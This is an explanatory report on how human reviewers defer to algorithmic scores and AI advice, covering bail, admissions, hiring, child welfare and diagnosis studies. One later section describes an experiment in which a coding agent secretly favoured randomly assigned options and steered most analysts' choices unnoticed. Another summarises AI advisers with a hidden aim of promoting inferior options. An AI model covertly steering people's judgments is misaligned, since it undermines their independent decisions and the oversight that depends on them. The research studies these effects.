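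Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans published a related model in 2020, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, in which an institution must decide whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices fit the institution's aims more closely, but the person needs a reason to spend effort learning about each option. An institution that wants this effort may do better to give the person authority and invest less in the AI's reliability.

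For the experiment, Dell’Acqua built job applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. Recruiters received either no tool or one of three tools, and the instructions stated how accurate their tool was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted. The approximate results, calculated from the study's regression estimates, were:

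| | No tool | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application with the 75%-accurate tool than with the 85%-accurate one, but the evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the less accurate tool had an advantage of borderline statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that advantage.

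The title also overstates the effect on attention. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, so the gap in reading time between the two tools came from the less accurate one making people read for longer. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better tool as making "a few" mistakes and the worse one as making "some", so it is unclear which difference the recruiters reacted to.

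#### Would higher stakes help?

If reviewers defer because checking takes effort, people with more to gain should check more carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task or little knowledge of it. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive caused much of the bias in earlier experiments.

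However, experts also know more than online workers, so they may catch errors more easily without trying harder. Paying people more tests incentives more directly, and Beck and colleagues found that it made no meaningful difference. They offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. An average participant could expect to gain about 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee, so the experiment is weak evidence about a reviewer whose promotion depends on careful work.

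### Trust after a run of correct outputs

A reviewer who does not know a system's error rate has to estimate it from experience, and a run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A system that is wrong 4% of the time, the break-even rate in the earlier example, has about a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of producing 50 correct outputs in a row. The run may also come from easy cases. If a lender's system handles salaried applicants well and self-employed applicants badly, a loan officer who sees only salaried applicants for a month will learn to trust it before seeing the cases it gets wrong.

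Reviewers often never learn whether an output was correct. A lender does not find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a long run of refusals may look correct only because nobody challenged them.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how people come to trust a system. In studies that Beck and colleagues review, people rely more on a system, and make more errors with it, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Other studies have found that seeing a system make a mistake leads to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on it.

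In their own experiment, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no measurable effect on how participants treated the next seven. But three suggestions are a very short run, and the later suggestions were the same mixture of right and wrong for everyone. In the 1993 flight simulation, volunteers' monitoring got worse only after about 20 minutes with a system whose reliability stayed constant. Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports that banks now worry about staff who have spent much longer than that working with AI models that are right most of the time.

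People can also trust a system before they have used it. A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed some participants about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with more favourable attitudes later accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better at the task.

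### Fear of blame

A reviewer may follow a recommendation despite believing it is wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge has to explain the decision if the tool recommended detention, but can cite the recommendation if it was for release.

McLaughlin and Spiess describe this as a recommendation-dependent preference. In their model, a reviewer chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. The institution and the reviewer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, but the reviewer also expects a personal penalty for a mistake made by going against the recommendation. The recommendation therefore affects the decision both by giving the reviewer information about the case and by changing the penalty the reviewer expects for a mistake.

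In a simplified example, wrongly releasing and wrongly detaining someone each cost 1. If the risk of harm is p, release has an expected cost of p and detention has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the judge releases when p is below 0.5. Now add a penalty of 2 for harm after an override. When the tool recommends detention, release has an expected cost of 3p, and the judge releases only when p is below 0.25:

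3p < 1 − p, so p < 0.25

When the tool recommends release, the judge still uses a threshold of 0.5 for detention. The recommendation therefore determines the outcome for every arrestee whose risk the judge puts between 0.25 and 0.5. If two equally accurate models disagree about one of these arrestees, whether that person is detained depends on which model the county chose.

McLaughlin and Spiess also give an example in which the judge and the tool hold different information. Each has a clue between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the arrestee will cause harm if the two clues add up to at least 1. The judge sees only their own clue and the tool's recommendation, which is detention whenever the tool's clue is above 0.5. With the costs above, the judge makes these errors:

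| | Wrongly released | Wrongly detained | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Recommendation, no penalty | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Recommendation, penalty of 2 | 3.9% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

The penalty raises the total error rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and the judge still does much better than without the tool. But wrongful detentions rise by more than half. A county that evaluated the tool by total errors would see a large improvement and could miss that, because of the judge's fear of blame, many of the remaining errors were now detentions of people who should have been released.

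McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when penalties are high and the reviewer has much better information than the tool, because the reviewer then gives up good evidence to follow poor advice. The penalty has the most influence in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure what will happen does not fear making a mistake.

Real penalties are often one-sided. A judge who detains someone harmless will rarely face criticism, because the mistake stays hidden. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about managers who reject a good applicant. They also show that a reviewer with no outside critic will behave exactly like one who faces a penalty if they treat the recommendation as the default and feel a loss relative to it more strongly than an equal gain. In the simplified example, a penalty of 2 has the same effect as weighing such losses three times as heavily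 as gains.

If the model is right, an institution should not simply have the tool recommend whatever it would decide by itself. When reviewers are afraid to override recommendations to detain, the tool should generally make fewer of them. It could also give no recommendation in borderline cases. Reviewers would then get less information from the tool, but they could use their own without fear of a penalty.

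#### Bail judges before elections

Elections give judges a temporary reason to worry more about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Its data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election in 2017. According to the paper's online appendix, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and about two thirds of those defendants were released before trial anyway.

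Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain shortly before the election, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny did not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

The result fits the blame model, in which a higher penalty for harm after an override leads to more detention. It also fits the simpler explanation that judges may want to look tough before an election. A judge who detains more high-risk defendants for that reason will agree with the algorithm more often without deferring to it. Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail judges is more direct evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. Under either explanation, the election made some detentions arbitrary, because a defendant's chance of release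 depended on how soon the judge faced election.

### When deference is rational

Deference is often the right choice. Collins points out that Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have done better by deferring more. Those with the 85% accurate tool decided correctly about 74% of the time, so overriding it lowered their accuracy by around 11 percentage points. Recruiters with the perfect tool did not always follow it either, although they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time.

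An override improves the outcome only if the reviewer is right and the system is wrong. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still have good reason to override it in a particular case. A judge who learns that the printout lists another person's conviction, for example, has information that the tool's overall accuracy does not reflect. A sensible reviewer would therefore follow a reliable system in ordinary cases and depart from it when the file contains a specific reason. But the reviewer has to read the file to find out whether the case is ordinary.

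It can still be rational for a single reviewer not to check. With the 2% error rate in the earlier example, the burden of each check (0.2) exceeds its benefit (0.1). Skipping it doesn't make the reviewer lazy or biased, and it leaves time for other work that may help applicants more.

### Why sensible deference can leave no check

An institution that keeps a person in charge usually expects that person to catch the system's mistakes. If every reviewer reasonably decides to defer to the score, nobody will catch them. The institution's records will show that a person approved each decision, but those approvals will add no information to the score.

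Checking is worth more to the institution than to the individual reviewer because one detected error can reveal many others. Suppose a reviewer finds that the system misreads a common payslip format, and the agency then corrects 20 other cases with the same fault. Correcting all 21 cases is worth 210, compared with 10 for a single case. Even at a 2% error rate, a check that could lead to such a discovery is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 210 = 2.1 to the institution, more than ten times its cost, but a reviewer who considers only the current case has no reason to make it.

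Reviewers can also keep deferring to a score after the conditions that made deference sensible have changed. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, checking would become worthwhile, but reviewers could learn this only by checking, which they have stopped doing. They would still override almost no scores, and managers might take that as a sign that the system still works well.

Adding reviewers does not help much if they all rely on the same score. When officials judge files independently, they tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague or an appeal panel may catch. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Andreas Fügener and colleagues in which advice from an algorithm made people's answers more alike, caused the group to lose knowledge that only some members had, and could make its combined decision worse. Beck and colleagues warn of a related problem in data labeling.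 Researchers often treat agreement between labelers as a sign of accuracy, but labelers who have all seen the same suggestion may agree on the same mistake.

If an agency trains its next model on approved decisions, the model will learn the errors that reviewers let through. If the agency also tests the model against approved decisions, it will count those errors as correct answers.

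## Whether arbitrary differences in a score reach the final decision

If reviewers defer to a score for any of these reasons, a different score for the same person should sometimes lead to a different decision. The more often this happens, the more model multiplicity matters in practice.

### Measuring influence without a correct answer

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, write algorithmic sensitivity as an average over individual people. They imagine two versions of each decision, identical except for the score on display. Let Y be 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if it is not. Then:

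algorithmic sensitivity = average of [Y(higher score shown) − Y(lower score shown)]

Both terms average over the same people, and "higher" means more favourable to the person. A negative value means reviewers react against the score.

Researchers can observe each decision with only one of a person's two scores shown, so they choose at random which score the reviewer sees. People shown with their higher score will then resemble, on average, people shown with their lower score, and the difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how sensitive the decisions are to the score.

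Sensitivity is an average, so it can be near zero when effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that, of 1,000 university applicants, 30 would get in only if admissions officers saw the higher score. Another 30 would get in only if they saw the lower one, perhaps because some officers distrust a high score that the essays do not support. The sensitivity would be zero even though 60 decisions depended on which score the officers saw.

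Sensitivity can be measured even in admissions, where there is no standard for the right decision, because the formula only compares two decisions about the same person. A university builds a class to satisfy several competing aims, and nothing that happens later proves that it should have accepted a particular applicant. Counting errors of commission, by contrast, requires knowing which advice was wrong. Skitka knew because the experimenters had planted the errors.

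For the same reason, the measure cannot show whether the score's influence was good. Sensitivity to the score is a sign of arbitrariness only when there was no good reason to show one score rather than the other, as when the scores come from two equally accurate models.

### Admissions officers with two equally good models

Lee and colleagues created that situation at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, and applications were rising. It wanted a score to help officers decide which files to read early and avoid overlooking strong applicants. No applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone.

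The researchers built two models of the same type to predict admission from the application form, essays and school record. They trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. On that cycle's early applicants, the first model ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 81% of the time, and the second did so 82% of the time. The second model's small advantage might not have lasted, because its older data could have been out of date.

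Officers saw a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the highest predicted chance of admission. For each of 19,545 applications, a random draw determined which of two models supplied the decile, and the officers did not know which one it was. Showing officers a score known to be worse would have been unethical. Switching between two defensible models avoids this problem, and a university could repeat the switch as a routine test of its staff.

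The models gave different deciles to 73.2% of applicants, or 14,305 people, and for these people the two deciles were about two apart on average. Officers admitted 4.4% of them when the higher score was on display and 4.0% when the lower one was. The estimated sensitivity is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points

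This rules out anything close to the 20-point sensitivity in the invented county. Lee and colleagues describe the officers' decisions as largely unaffected by which score they saw, which is reasonable if "largely" refers to percentage points.

However, few of these applicants would have been admitted in any case. Relative to an admission rate of 4.0%, the best estimate is an 11% increase and the top of the interval is a 27% increase, so the experiment does not rule out that seeing the higher score raised an average applicant's chances by a quarter. The best estimate amounts to a net 60 or so extra admissions among the 14,305 applicants, and the top of the interval to about 150, at a university that admitted about 1,060 people from the whole pool. An experiment with a standard error of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 percentage points or more.

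#### A sign error in the results by size of disagreement

If officers followed the score, applicants whose two scores were far apart should have gained most from the higher one. Lee and colleagues checked this by splitting the results by the size of the gap, but half of their table has the wrong signs. Where the first model gave the higher score and the gap was three deciles, officers admitted 5.31% of applicants after seeing the higher score and 1.57% after seeing the lower one. The effect is therefore +3.7 percentage points, but the table prints −3.7. The other five gap rows for that group have the same error. The group's overall figure of +0.29 is correct, and the rows average to a positive number only after their signs are reversed.

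The corrected effects, in percentage points, are below. The last column combines both groups, weighted by size.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | First model higher | Second model higher | Combined (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 (1.1) |
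| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 (2.1) |

Lee and colleagues discount the three-decile result partly because its sign differs from those of the neighbouring rows. With the correct sign, it agrees with the two-decile row and with the three-decile result for the other group. The result, which has a p-value of 0.001, also remains significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons.

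The five-decile results point firmly in the opposite direction, but they rest on about a dozen admissions. Pooling everyone with a gap of at least two deciles gives an effect of +1.1 points (standard error 0.4), while a cutoff of at least four gives −0.7 points (standard error 0.8). Neither estimate is strong evidence, because choosing the grouping after seeing the results can produce either answer. As Lee and colleagues concluded, the effect still does not grow steadily with the gap, but the corrected table is more compatible with some sensitivity at moderate gaps than the printed one is.

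There is a similar slip in the paper's check on stronger candidates, the 3,561 people with conflicting scores who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 points, but its admission rates imply about +0.5, with a standard error of about 1. It also describes the two individually significant results as opposite, but both are positive.

#### What a small effect could mean

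Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but treated a difference of a decile or two as noise. Lee and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. This matters to a university that wants to rely on the result, because officers who ignore small differences might still react if an update moved an applicant from decile 3 to decile 9.

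Admission rates rose with the displayed decile, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores influenced decisions. This evidence is weak because the models predict admission from the same record that the officers read, so admission rates would rise with the score even if no officer looked at it.

The two models also learned from different years of applicants. Some of their disagreement may reflect real changes in whom the university wanted, so the experiment did not isolate differences due purely to chance, such as those from a random seed.

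### Analysts with an AI agent that had a random preference

A trial of AI agents by the AI company Anthropic found a far larger effect. Agents are systems that carry out work in many steps, such as writing and running the code for a statistical analysis. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

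To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend the service to all its farms or discontinue it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices the analysts faced. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and compare farms' changes over time or adjust statistically for differences between farms. They could assess all the members or only the enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice.

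For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin flip matches anyone's choice half the time. The same formula as in the admissions experiment applies, with one of the two options in place of a favourable decision:

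share following the agent = 50% + sensitivity ÷ 2

A following rate of 86% corresponds to a sensitivity of 72 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Agreement was lowest on which farms to assess (81%) and highest on how to measure productivity (92%).

Many analysts probably had no opinion when the agent gave its own. But in 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a side. These analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then argued for the other option and in 6% of those where it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's alternative in a single line.

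#### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done.

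Analysts' confidence ratings also did not reveal which of them had always followed the agent. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who followed it on all four choices averaged 71, and those who resisted at least once averaged 73, 新智元 reports. An office that reads its reviewers' written reasons to check whether they reached their own view could therefore be reading reasons that came from the system.

#### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

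The agent's preference on the final question had less influence. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069).

By that stage, an analyst's recommendation largely depended on whether the estimate reached the increase in productivity that the cooperative's board wanted, about 3% to 4%. Each earlier choice could move the estimate by several points. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A reviewer who examines only the final step can therefore judge independently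 but still rely on an estimate produced by a series of random assignments.

#### How far the result applies

The cooperative was fictional and its data were synthetic, so nobody's livelihood was at stake. According to KIberblick, the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

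The agent was also instructed to take a side. Without such instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. In ordinary use, then, the agent would push all the analysts who work with it in the same direction, and the arbitrary element would be their employer's choice of agent. The analysts' agreement could look like independent confirmation.

The result also does not show automation bias as defined here, because both options were reasonable, the agent gave genuine arguments, and the analysts neglected no decisive evidence against its advice. Analysts who used the agent also seemed to do better work. Serious errors of method or coding appeared in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent and 6 of the 11 done without it, although the analysts who worked without it had chosen to do so and may have differed in skill. Following the agent may have been sensible, even though the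 choice of method depended on a coin toss.

### Adding and removing a recommendation

The admissions officers saw a score and the analysts saw a preferred option. Most institutions introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell whether a recommendation has its own effect, apart from the information in the underlying score.

#### Kentucky bail

Kentucky introduced them at different times. Its pretrial officers were already using a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A total of up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer described the case to a judge over the phone, sometimes mentioning the risk level, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

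In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to compare two theories. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level. If a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a mistake, release without money bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The second theory is a form of the blame model in which the legislature shares responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime.

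Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so the change in their treatment indicates how treatment of the others would have changed without the law. Relative to that baseline, decisions to release without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

A second method compares defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. Both the recommendation and the label, "moderate" or "high", change at this line. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright subtracts the difference that already existed there before the law. This gives an increase of around 40%.

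Both figures may be too large because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. For those judges, the figures combine the effect of the level with the effect of the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently been using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

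These are relative increases. Judges released 32% of all defendants without money bail before the law, and an increase of 30% to 40% from that level would be 10 to 13 percentage points.

Another check is limited to defendants charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors. Judges had little need of a checklist to see that these defendants were low risk, so hearing the risk level could have added little to what they knew. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

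The results show that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability, and they do not establish that fear of blame was the reason. The same increase would appear if judges felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or if they followed the recommendation because it spared them from giving a reason.

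Kentucky's legislature made the change to reduce the number of people in jail, so the general shift towards release was not arbitrary, but outcomes near the cutoff could still be. If an officer records one point too many for a defendant who should score 13, the defendant loses the recommendation, and Albright's estimates suggest that the defendant's chance of release without money bail also falls.

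Research on criminal sentencing provides a more direct example of such clerical mistakes affecting decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishment based on a calculation. Officials sometimes miscalculated, and the wrongly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed.

#### Immigration detention

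US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change in 2017. Its risk-assessment tool could previously recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After the change it never recommended release, but officers could still order it.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions, after the tool stopped recommending release. Officers followed its recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before, so their overrides did not make up for the missing release recommendations. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

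The drop of five percentage points is an average over everyone, including the many people for whom the old tool would have recommended detention. If the whole drop came from people who lost a recommendation for release, the average effect on them was much larger. For instance, if the old tool recommended release in 10% of cases, those people's chance of release fell by an average of 50 percentage points.

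Hausman relies on how sudden the change was. Gradual shifts in whom ICE arrested could not easily cause an abrupt drop, although another policy that began at the same moment could. Albright adds that the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations. Hausman's study therefore cannot show which of the two the officers were responding to, unlike the Kentucky study.

### What could explain the contrast

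The results are closer in relative terms than they first appear. The interval for the admissions officers extends up to a 27% increase, just below Albright's range for Kentucky. But the best estimate for admissions is much lower, and the results for the analysts in Anthropic's trial were in a different range. The four studies differ in many ways, so comparing them can rule out some simple explanations but can't establish any.

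#### One input or a default

The admissions officers considered the score alongside essays, recommendation letters and a school record. They used it to choose which files to look at, not to decide whom to admit. In Kentucky, by contrast, release without money bail became the default, and judges had to give a reason to depart from it.

Albright's study tests part of this explanation, because a recommendation was added without changing how the score was calculated. No study here varied how much other evidence reviewers had. Lee and colleagues suggest that their university's holistic review may have weakened the score's influence, but they note that they did not vary the review process.

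Judges in the Dane County trial received a recommendation along with the scores, yet Lee and colleagues report that the printout had little overall effect on their decisions. One possible reason is that a recommendation can only change a decision when it differs from what the judge would have decided anyway. Kentucky's law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, when judges had been granting it in 32%, so the recommendation very often differed from their usual practice. A recommendation that mostly matched existing practice could change far fewer decisions.

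A score's influence on decisions may also fade. Lee and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient toward young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

#### A number or an argument

The agent argued for one option and rarely explained to the analysts why a competent person might prefer the other. KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. A decile contains no reasons that an admissions officer could repeat in a written explanation.

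Recommendations can have a large effect without an argument, as Kentucky's did. These studies don't test whether adding an argument increases that effect. Anthropic's trial had no group whose agent stated a preference without defending it. The agent also did much of the coding, so participants may have accepted its option because doing so was less work.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence, an experiment in which 233 people rated options for everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Those with the hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8 times, and most people still called them helpful. One-sided advice is clearly more persuasive than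 neutral advice, but the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the recommendation alone.

#### Hierarchy

ICE officers work under supervisors who can reverse them, and those reversals became more common. An officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to order a release. This fits the fall in releases, but Hausman's study did not vary supervision separately from the tool. The officers might have released fewer people even without pressure from their supervisors.

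Supervisors can't fully explain the results across the four studies. Kentucky's judges made their decisions without a supervisor on the phone, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial held the title of lead analyst, with nobody to overrule them.

#### Time

Kentucky's judges had a few minutes for each case, which left little time to form a view strong enough to outweigh a recommendation. However, Anthropic's analysts spent a median of 65 minutes on a single task and still followed the agent on most choices. The admissions officers were under growing time pressure but showed little sensitivity to the scores. None of the four studies randomly assigned people more or less time, so the effect of time in these settings is unknown.

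#### Expertise

One possible explanation is that admissions officers judge applications for a living, while the analysts were working in an unfamiliar field. Anthropic's trial allows a rough check of this. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts, and none of them was an expert on farming.

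In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science completed the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and checked the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

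The two results are compatible. Expertise helps a person recognise an invalid solution, but Anthropic's analysts were choosing between two valid options, so there was no mistake for an expert to catch. The same is true when two equally good models give different scores to an applicant whose file could support either decision. An officer who knows the field may recognise that the case is close but still not know which score to believe.

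## Whether reviewers catch wrong scores, and what helps them

Some scores are plainly wrong because a database query failed, a clerk opened the wrong record, or the model failed on an unfamiliar kind of case. An institution that keeps a person in charge of the decision usually counts on that person to notice these errors.

An agency's own files rarely show whether reviewers catch wrong scores. Staff who use RisCanvi, the Catalan tool that predicts reoffending, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Yet only 18% of the tool's positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate does not show which errors a careful reviewer could have spotted in the file. To find that out, researchers need cases where they know the score is wrong and can see what the reviewer did with it.

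### A faulty child-welfare score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation ("screen in"). In August 2016 the county gave the workers a tool that condensed hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

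Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the score that each family should have had. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

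Workers screened in 66% of all cases with the label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices. When social workers visited families in that range, they accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

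This pattern does not prove that workers noticed anything odd about the scores. Workers who never looked at the scores would produce the same pattern, because a call about a child in danger is itself evidence of risk. But workers did not simply ignore the tool. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%.

That increase is hard to attribute to the displayed score. Among families who should have had the label, the screen-in rate was about the same whatever score workers saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. If workers had been responding to the score, the rate should not have risen for families whose scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in county policy or in the type of calls that could explain the increase. Perhaps the tool changed how workers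 read the records in general.

They attribute the good results mainly to the information workers could still see. This included the call and the original records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret that history without a score.

### Forecasts that nobody could check

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. They also received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. At random, 108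 participants were assigned to accept the recommendation, and the other 184 could change it.

The researchers did not add errors to the recommendations, which were often quite inaccurate already. People who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and this made the forecasts slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 among those who had to accept the recommendations.

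Participants also changed the least accurate recommendations less often, and by less, than the others. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they intervened, they moved the least accurate recommendations by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

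But large errors in this task were often invisible to participants. Suppose a profile suggests the 50th percentile and the student actually placed in the 85th. A recommendation of 50 is then wrong by 35 percentiles, even though it is a sensible reading of the profile. Unlike the hotline workers, who had information from the call, participants had only the same nine facts as the model and no feedback on their earlier forecasts, so they had little basis for telling a bad recommendation from a good one.

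Bail and credit scores are also forecasts. A judge can discover that a conviction on the printout belongs to someone else, but cannot tell from the file that an arrestee scored as low-risk will miss court. A test of reviewers should fault them only for missing errors they could have discovered.

### Wrong diagnoses

Diagnosis is a fairer test because the correct answer already exists when the doctor sees the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of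 the six recommendations.

| | All advice correct | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

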